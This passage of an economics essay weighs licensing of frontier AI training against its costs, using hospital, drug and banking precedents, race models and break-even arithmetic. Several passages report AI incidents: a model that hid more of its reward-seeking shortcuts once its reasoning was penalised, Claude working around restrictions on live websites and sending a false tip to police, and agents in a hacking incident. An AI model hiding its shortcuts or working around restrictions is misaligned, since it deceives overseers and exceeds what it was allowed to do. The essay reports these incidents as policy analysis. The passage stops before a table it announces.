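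Delaying training does different harm from delaying release. If the computation that leading developers use for training grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in three months. A developer that waited three months for permission while its rivals went ahead would start with a run only two-thirds as large as theirs. If every developer waited equally long, none would gain on another, but users would see slower progress.

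Amodei has proposed a delay of that general kind. As VandeHei and Allen describe the plan, the law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Customers could still buy the new model during the wait, but later models would arrive more slowly. If a generation of models takes six months and all research stopped during a 90-day wait, developers would produce four generations in three years instead of six. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If all research stopped during that wait, a six-month generation would take about 8% longer. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks.

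### Hospital licences that outlasted their reason

American certificate-of-need laws resemble a capped licence more closely than any current proposal for AI does. They require a hospital to persuade a state agency that the public needs a new building or service before adding it. In many states, existing hospitals can object at the hearing. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and from 1974 Congress pressed the other states to follow.

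Certificate-of-need laws were meant to solve a real problem. Insurers and the government paid hospitals whatever their care cost, so a hospital with too many beds could fill them at their expense. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying a fixed amount per case in 1983, which removed much of that incentive. Congress repealed the federal requirement for these laws a few years later, but more than 30 states still had them in the mid-2020s.

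Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan (1998), in *Does Removing Certificate-of-Need Regulations Lead to a Surge in Health Care Spending?*, compared states over time, controlling for other regulations and local differences. Long-established certificate-of-need laws were associated with 5% lower spending per person on acute hospital care, but with no significant reduction in total health spending. States with these laws had about 2% fewer beds, higher costs per admission and higher hospital profits. Spending did not surge in states that repealed them. The higher profits are hard to reconcile with Posner's assumption of full dissipation, because hospitals that had spent the whole gain on winning certificates should have looked no more profitable than others, apart from lucky winners.

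Evidence on the quality of care is mixed. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) studied about 900,000 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery. They found that the odds of death were 22% higher in states without certificate-of-need laws, perhaps because each hospital there did fewer operations. Verdi DiSesa and colleagues (2006) used a surgical database from later years and found no difference. Both studies compared states, which may differ in many other ways.

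David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad (2010) had a better design in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, because they followed one state before and after repeal. After Pennsylvania dropped its law in 1996, the number of hospitals offering bypass surgery rose by about half. Patients moved towards better surgeons, but the new surgical units were expensive. Cutler and his colleagues concluded that the expense roughly cancelled out the benefit.

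A cap on entry may do society little harm when entry is expensive and newcomers do much the same thing as existing firms. Hospitals that offer a standard operation fit that description better than AI developers do, since a new developer may bring a cheaper method that everyone later copies. Three features of the hospital case do carry over to AI licensing: the open-ended test of "need", the chance for existing firms to object, and the survival of the law for decades after its main justification had weakened.

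### What drug approval cost

Drug approval is a better guide to release approval for AI. Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed time. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug worked and get the FDA's approval before selling it.

Sam Peltzman estimated the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before the change to model how many new drugs companies would introduce each year, given the size of the market, and compared the predictions with what happened. Introductions fell from about 42 a year to about 16, a drop the model did not predict. Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all American spending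 on medicines.

Something other than the law may have caused part of the decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had not made the same change. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the 1960s, but it also fell about threefold in Britain. If the United States would have had the same decline as Britain without the American rules, those rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the sixfold increase implied by the American figures alone.

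Peltzman's method is weaker on the benefits. He judged whether drugs worked partly by whether their sales lasted, but doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years if nobody has to run the trial that would show it doesn't work. His study also can't separate the effects of the 1962 law's two requirements, that companies prove a drug is effective and that they wait for consent before selling it. That matters for AI because the older system of objections had already kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market.

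A later reform better isolates the harm caused by delay. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years. Much of the harm from an approval system may therefore come from understaffing, which money can fix, and less from the standard that applicants have to meet.

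Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) how well this model would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as requiring a minimum set of experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They found that it fits AI poorly in several ways. Developers keep updating a model and other companies build on it, so it is less clear what counts as the product than it is with a drug, which is a fixed substance. The possible harms of AI are so uncertain that nobody can put probabilities on them, and harm may spread from one system or user to others. They did not rule approval out, and thought that better testing methods and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems.

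*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, but it too sets out preparations that governments should make first. It notes that the FDA has approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have a stated medical purpose that a trial can test. Because a general-purpose model has no such purpose, an agency would have to decide which of its many uses to examine, and each use it added would lengthen the wait for a decision.

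### Who has lobbied for licensing

Regulatory capture means that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation themselves, because it can protect them from competitors. An expensive licence can still make an established developer richer, as long as it costs rivals more. On this theory, leading developers should favour strict entry conditions and trailing developers should oppose them.

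The first round of lobbying, in 2023, fitted the theory that leading firms favour licensing because they can afford it better than their rivals. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which then led the field, asked Congress for an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president Brad Smith soon supported the idea, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. The theory fitted poorly in May 2025, when Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, although OpenAI was still a leader and could have afforded the process better than most. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 that September, but it is not a licensing law.

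In June 2026 Amodei called for legal power to block dangerous models. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Other executives had a different reason to want formal rules. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that people at frontier companies found the administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything President Biden had proposed. A company can prefer a predictable licence to an unpredictable one without expecting it to keep competitors out.

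By July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating AI. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the US government's role. The table draws on the comparison of five companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) and adds a judgement of how well each position fits the theory.

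| Company | Position on government control, as of November 2026 | Does it fit capture theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test frontier models and block dangerous releases | Yes, since it is a leader, though some of its proposals would slow leaders most |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no stated power to halt releases | Only partly, since a leader should want more |
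| Google | Developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Yes as to who would run the system, but the body would have no general power to block models |
| Microsoft | Licences to deploy powerful models, and licensed data centres for training (2023 plan) | Yes, since it owns many data centres |
| Meta | No review before release; a delay of even a month could cost the country its lead | Yes, since it is behind the leaders |

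Some of the leaders' other choices are harder to explain as a bid for protection. In July 2026 Nvidia organised a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. These models are cheap, follow behind the leaders' own and help to hold down the leaders' prices, so leaders seeking protection should have welcomed the restrictions. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all missing from the letter at first, which fits that motive, but that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later when people noticed, while Anthropic did not. Nvidia had its own interest in opposing the restrictions, since it sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model.

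Critics of Anthropic point to its position in the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked for a slowdown in September. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word, because big companies created these rules and had no need to take them over later. When a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked in October, some safety advocates also objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company agreed to change it.

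Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of Amodei's November plan. The rise is consistent with investors expecting a licence to weaken rivals, but they may equally have been relieved that the proposed limits were mild. A single morning's trading in a newly listed company is also poor evidence. It would be more informative to know whether smaller developers lost value at the same time.

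The plan's content is better evidence than its reception. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Assessments and audits are mostly fixed costs, so they would weigh more on small rivals unless the law exempted those rivals. The speed limit would instead weigh most on whoever is ahead, because a developer gains most from using its newest model for research when that model is better than anyone else's. A compulsory wait before such use would give followers time to catch up, provided that they could keep working with the models they already had.

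## Which safety benefits could offset the losses

The economic case for licensing frontier training rests on an externality, which here means harm to people other than the decision-maker. A developer whose model causes a catastrophe can lose everything it owns, but the harm to everyone else may be far larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion. A precaution that cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 billion a year to the world but only $500 million to the developer. If the precaution cost $2 billion a year, a developer that considered only its own losses would not take it.

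Changing the price of AI doesn't correct this. In an ordinary polluting industry, a monopolist's high price reduces sales and therefore pollution, as James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). But a frontier model may be dangerous even if nobody buys it, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it.

Reducing the number of developers corrects only part of the problem. When several compete, each ignores the damage that a disaster it caused would do to the others' businesses. A sole developer has no rivals to harm, but it still doesn't bear the public's losses.

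A claimed safety benefit can't justify a cap or an exclusive right if safety conditions that any developer can meet would be enough to produce it. In that case, the government could get the benefit without most of the losses Posner described.

A licence should also get credit only for what it adds to existing commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the September terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors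 have no deadline for finishing their work.

### Checks before and during training

Approval at release comes too late if someone steals the model first or if the developer's own use of it causes harm. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so they wanted a risk assessment before training and no large jumps in capability between model generations.

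One way to make such an assessment is a safety case, which nuclear power and aviation already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. The developer writes the argument, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or company board makes the decision. All three treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

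In their illustration, a developer has to show that its model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to do such harm, and supports this with test results. The argument includes a margin for later improvements, but the developer has to write a new case if, for instance, further training uses more than 10% of the original computation.

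Before training starts, there is no model to test, so a safety case would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models and on commitments an inspector could check. These commitments could cover how the developer will protect the model, when it will pause training to run tests, and which results would end the run.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested whether safety cases reduce risk, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance. The argument that a model is too weak to do harm will also fail as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Without that argument, developers would have to show that their safeguards hold, or that a model will not use its dangerous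 abilities. Nobody yet knows how to show either reliably for much more dangerous systems, so an agency that applied the standard strictly might have to refuse every application.

That would be a large loss, but it would not come from limiting the number of developers, since any number of them could submit safety cases.

### What a training licence would have caught in 2026

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes the clearest fault in training itself. During one run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Requiring permission to begin the run would not have prevented this, because nobody had planned it. An inspection during training might have found it if the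 inspector had compared the model's written reasoning with its actions.

Most of the year's other known incidents arose after training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A licence for the decision to train alone would not have covered these incidents, but a condition on how developers test and use models internally could have prevented many of them.

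Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so even a strict licence for frontier training runs might not have covered it. The police objected most to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip. A reporting deadline would address that delay more cheaply than a licence.

METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also concerned how AI agents behaved and worked together once they were running. The weakness that led to June's export controls was in the safeguards of a finished model, so release approval would have been more relevant than a training licence.

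A better argument for a training licence comes from METR's work on AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR then examined the company's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

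METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months after the date it applied to. A licensing agency could have made Anthropic answer the question before the next training run. But the agency would have faced delays too. METR's wider study of Anthropic took about eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If an agency began such a study only when a developer applied, the developer would wait more than two months. Evaluators already inside the company could do much of the work before it applied.

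METR found these weaknesses without a licensing requirement because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access. A licence would require developers to give evaluators access and would impose a consequence if the evaluators were not satisfied.

### Would fewer developers cut fewer corners?

Supporters of a cap or an exclusive right argue that rivals neglect safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this argument, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

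A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the probability of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

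s = μ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 6), 2 teams | Same, 5 teams |
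|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 78% | 86% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Where the risk is greatest, cutting the number of teams from five to two still leaves at least an even chance of disaster.

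In the model, a sole team would choose perfect safety because competition is the only reason to skimp on it. A real developer with an exclusive right would still save time and money by doing less testing, and would not bear most of the public's losses. Exclusivity would therefore improve safety less than it does in the model.

The model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, can be used to compare reducing the number of developers with imposing rules on all of them. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers divide their computation between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Faster capabilities research improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe.

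In this model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Total hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With Gan's figures for three developers, the required reduction is 0.0825, or about 8.3 percentage points. Developers acting under a common rule would accept the delay for only 0.25 points, because they would count the danger to one another and could not win the prize from one another by hurrying.

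| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three race, but each must spend 25% of its computation on safety | Not reported | 53.6% |
| One of three slows to the pace of a common rule | Not reported | 57% |
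| A common speed rule binds all three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common speed rule binds all three, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

Removing a competitor reduces the risk about as much as requiring all three developers to spend more on safety, and much less than the full speed limit does. Gan does not set N to 1 in the formula, but doing so leaves only r, the same figure as under a common speed limit. Statutory exclusivity would then reduce the risk as much as the speed limit, but it would also give one developer a monopoly.

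These percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing developers spend half their computation on capability research, and chose κ to fit. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out harm to everyone else, so the pace it sets is not the best one for society.

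Two models differ on whether a race is inevitable without a government rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on "the Suicide Region", models two rivals who race however bad the catastrophe would be. A player that stops gives up the prize without becoming safer if a rival's AI would cause the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a less gloomy result. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading AI has moved ahead of safety research, and either firm can pause and restart. Both race while the danger is low, but once it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. However, the firms respond only to the danger to their own profits, so they may still race at a level of risk that the public would reject.

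Behavioural evidence suggests that safety depends on the gap between competitors as well as their number. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended more on how the competition was going than on the level of risk or their attitudes to it. A cap that left one strong licensee and one struggling one could therefore still produce a dangerous race.

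These models give different results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Frontier developers train one AI system after another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better. Their result is a reason to tell a regulator, and perhaps rivals, how capable internal systems are, which a licence can require without a cap.

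Competition can also improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability and customers' demand for reliable systems can change the outcome of a race. But customers cannot observe how a developer uses an unreleased model, so they cannot reward the developer for using it safely.

### Fewer sites to protect from theft

A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of the whole training programme. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a model from its developer and proposes five levels of security. A licence could require a particular level before training begins, a safety condition that an inspector can check.

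Having a single project might also improve security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares centralised and competing efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and harder. If it employed as many people and occupied as many buildings as several companies, it could also offer attackers as many openings.

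Some invented numbers show why it is hard to tell whether a single project would be safer than several. If each of three developers has a 10% chance per year of having its best model stolen, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft per year is 27%. A single project with a 10% chance would be much safer, but the benefit would disappear if its importance attracted enough attacks to raise that chance to 27%. A security rule that halved the risk at each of the three companies would reduce the combined chance to 14% and leave all three in business.

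Forethought concludes that a single project's models would probably be harder to steal, but that attackers would also try harder to steal them. Governments could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. The security case for exclusivity therefore depends on showing that a government could protect one developer adequately but not three.

### The ability to pause

Under a licensing rule, training cannot go ahead until officials approve it, whereas an emergency order stops training only once officials act. Licensing therefore has the greatest advantage if capabilities could rise sharply before officials understood what was happening.

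METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed makes that possibility more serious, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

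A pause reduces risk only if people use the time well. Gan separates the danger of training new models, which stops during a pause, from the danger of existing models, which continues. In his main example, a year of safety research cuts later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been, so a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The size of this benefit is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, not a result of the model. If people learned half as much from a year of research and the starting risk remained 75%, the same formula would give about 57%.

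In Gan's model, a single developer that slows to the common pace achieves only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve by binding all three, because its rivals slow only partly. A licence could bind every domestic developer at once without reducing their number.

Having fewer developers would make a pause easier to monitor, but an agency can already monitor a handful of companies. A single national project might be harder to pause. Forethought points out that if a government created the project to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment could be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

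### Profits that make firms careful

Some economists have argued that monopoly profits make firms safer. The argument comes from banking, where a bank's charter value is the value of the future profits it would lose if it failed. Suppose a bank's charter value is $900 million, and a reckless investment would earn an extra $50 million but have a 10% chance of destroying the bank. The expected loss is $90 million, so the bank refuses. If competition reduces the charter value to $400 million, the expected loss falls to $40 million and the bank takes the gamble.

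Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, found evidence for this among large American banks. He inferred a bank's market power from the ratio of its market value to the book value of its assets. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, who evidently thought them less likely to fail. Keeley argued that growing competition had reduced charter values and encouraged the risk-taking that led to bank failures in the 1980s.

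Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz (2000) developed the theory in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. Governments can discourage gambling by requiring bank owners to put more of their own money at risk. But this capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits, which are the owners' other reason to be cautious. Hellmann and his colleagues showed that capital requirements can work better when combined with a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors. They therefore preferred a price control, which did not require a cap on the number of banks.

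Later work made the case less clear. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló (2005) pointed out that banks with market power also charge borrowers more interest, which may lead borrowers to take bigger risks and so make the bank's loans riskier. In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) used data from 69 countries for 1980 to 1997. They found that banking crises were less common where a few banks held most of the assets, but more common where rules restricted competition. The second finding counts against using entry restrictions to make an industry safer.

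Another weakness of the analogy with AI is that the harm may far exceed the firm's value. In the opening example, doubling the developer's value to $1 trillion would make the precaution worth $1 billion to the developer, but the precaution would cost $2 billion and be worth $10 billion to the world.

Even if firms spent the whole monopoly profit competing for a licence, the winner would still have a reason to be careful, because it would lose future profits if the government revoked the licence. But the spending would be wasted from society's point of view. A government that can revoke licences can also threaten a profitable developer with the loss of its business without capping the number of licences. The threat may be more believable without a cap, because a government that depends on one developer may not dare to shut it down.

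### What concentration puts at risk

Forethought's main objection to a single project is political. If one organisation controlled the most capable AI, there would be no comparable developer to compete with it or expose its misconduct. The organisation would also have little reason to sell its best systems, so the gap in power between it and everyone else could grow.

Forethought thinks concentrating development in a single project would increase the risk of a coup and, at worst, a permanent dictatorship. A government closely tied to the project could use it against opponents, and a small group inside the project could secretly train models to obey that group. With several developers, more outsiders would have the skill to detect this and a reason to report it.

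Better design could reduce these dangers. A law could require the project to publish its risk assessments, stay out of lobbying, and let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But Forethought notes that these protections would be policies that those in power could reverse, while a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Outside scrutiny has already been useful. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, which develops its own AI models, found a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. An exclusive developer could still invite outside testers, but fewer people elsewhere would have the equipment and experience to do the work.

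A single project is also a single point of failure, but whether one project is riskier than several depends on the kind of harm. If each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, and the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Having fewer developers helps if one runaway model is enough to cause a catastrophe, because it lowers the chance that any developer fails. But if society needs at least one trustworthy AI system, perhaps to defend computer networks or check another developer's model, having several helps because they are less likely to all fail. Developers that copy each other's methods may fail together, which would weaken both effects.

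Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses that it is very uncertain. It thinks governments could regulate much of the racing between Western companies without merging them. Nobody has measured the large political risks behind this judgement, but they mean that exclusivity has safety drawbacks as well as economic ones.

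### Developers outside the licence

All these benefits shrink if dangerous training takes place beyond the licence's reach. Suppose that licensed American developers account for 60% of the risk and that the licence reduces their share by 40%. Total risk then falls by 24%. If the licence also drives some work abroad or below the threshold, and this raises the risk from all other sources by a tenth, the net reduction is 20%.

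The share of the risk that a licence covers depends on the danger. Most of the risk of losing control of a model more capable than any before it may come from the few developers at the frontier, whom a licence would cover. Developers behind the frontier matter more for misuse of existing capabilities. No agency can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If such a model matches a licensed one six months later, the licence has delayed the misuse by six months at most, unless defenders use that time to prepare.

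An American cap could also leave the competition between governments as intense as before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival country. Forethought expects that merging American projects would prompt China to speed up and centralise its own. If governments developed AGI together, in an international project of the kind that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines, they could reduce the gap in coverage, but they would concentrate power still further unless they could restrain one another.

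Developers below the threshold are a growing problem because the computation needed for a given capability is falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, a capability that now requires ten times the threshold would require less than the threshold in a little over two years.

Chip controls can close part of the gap. The American chip rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot expects that its major releases could take twice as long, which suggests that the rule may slow Chinese followers substantially, although that forecast assumes a complete loss of access and comes from unnamed sources. If the rule increased the followers' delay from six months to a year, an American training licence would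 control each new capability for twice as long.

But the chip rule limits how much computation Chinese developers can use and sets no safety conditions for what they train. It does nothing about models they have already released, and better methods will let them do more with the chips they have. At the same rate of improvement, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could match a run eight times as large after two years. A developer that fell behind might also cut more corners to catch up, as the players in the race experiment did.

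## Comparing the losses with the safety benefits

Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, or say with any confidence how much a licence would lower it. The losses from licensing are somewhat easier to estimate, so one can start with them and work out the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the yearly probability of a given harm that would offset those losses.

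### Finding the break-even point

Let C be the extra yearly cost of a licence and L the loss from a catastrophe. If the licence lowers the yearly probability of that catastrophe by Δp, it prevents an expected loss of Δp × L each year. It breaks even when

Δp = C/L

The capped licence in the earlier example costs society $18 billion a year if developers spend all of their extra profit on winning and keeping licences, and $2 billion if they spend none of it. The licence breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of a $10 trillion harm by 0.18 percentage points in the first case, or 0.02 points in the second. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), so a $10 trillion harm is equivalent to a million deaths.

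| Size of the harm | Break-even cut if the licence costs $18 billion | If it costs $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Impossible | Impossible |
| $100 billion | 18 points | 2 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.18 points | 0.02 points |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.0018 points | 0.0002 points |

The FRONTIER Act counts property damage of just over $1 billion as catastrophic. Preventing one incident of that size every year, with certainty, would not offset the losses from either version of the cap.

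The size of the risk also limits how much good a licence can do. If the yearly probability of the $10 trillion harm is 0.1%, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The $18 billion licence would then lose more than it saves even if it removed all of the risk, and the $2 billion licence would have to remove a fifth of the risk to break even. If the probability is 1%, the $18 billion licence has to remove 18% of the risk and the $2 billion licence 2%.

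Some insiders think the risk is at least that high. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) responds to warnings from Anthropic staff, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, which is about 1% a year if spread evenly. This is one person's judgement, and extinction would be a far larger harm than a $10 trillion loss.

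There is less optimism about how much of the risk a law could remove. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in early 2025, and the experts were not very hopeful overall. A licence that removes 2% of the risk is more plausible than one that removes 18%.

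### What the licence is compared with

A licence with a cap can look worthwhile compared with doing nothing, even when the cap itself adds more cost than benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly probability of the $10 trillion harm is 1%. An uncapped licence costs $1 billion a year and lowers the probability to 0.8%. Adding a cap costs another $18 billion a year and lowers it to 0.7%. The capped licence prevents $30 billion a year in expected harm at a cost of $19 billion, but the cap accounts for $18 billion of the cost and only $10 billion of the benefit.

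Compared with no licence, the capped licence prevents $30 billion of expected harm at a cost of $19 billion, so it passes. But the uncapped licence prevents $20 billion of harm at a cost of only $1 billion. Adding the cap therefore prevents another $10 billion of harm at a cost of another $18 billion, a net loss of $8 billion a year. C and Δp should both be measured relative to the best policy the government could otherwise carry out, including any commitments developers already keep.

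The licence also competes with measures against other disasters. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one alone is worth the cost. This matters most for programmes that take a large share of national income. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so $18 billion is about 0.06% of it, and the licence probably interacts little with other programmes.

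### Delay, lost treatments and added risk

The $18 billion and $2 billion figures leave out several effects that could be larger. The table adds them one at a time, still assuming a harm of $10 trillion. The three-month delay costs users $2.5 billion, as in the earlier example. The 1,000 deaths, an invented figure, are of patients who would have lived if AI had helped to develop a treatment sooner, and each death is valued at $10 million. The last row shows the result if the licence pushes some work to less careful developers.

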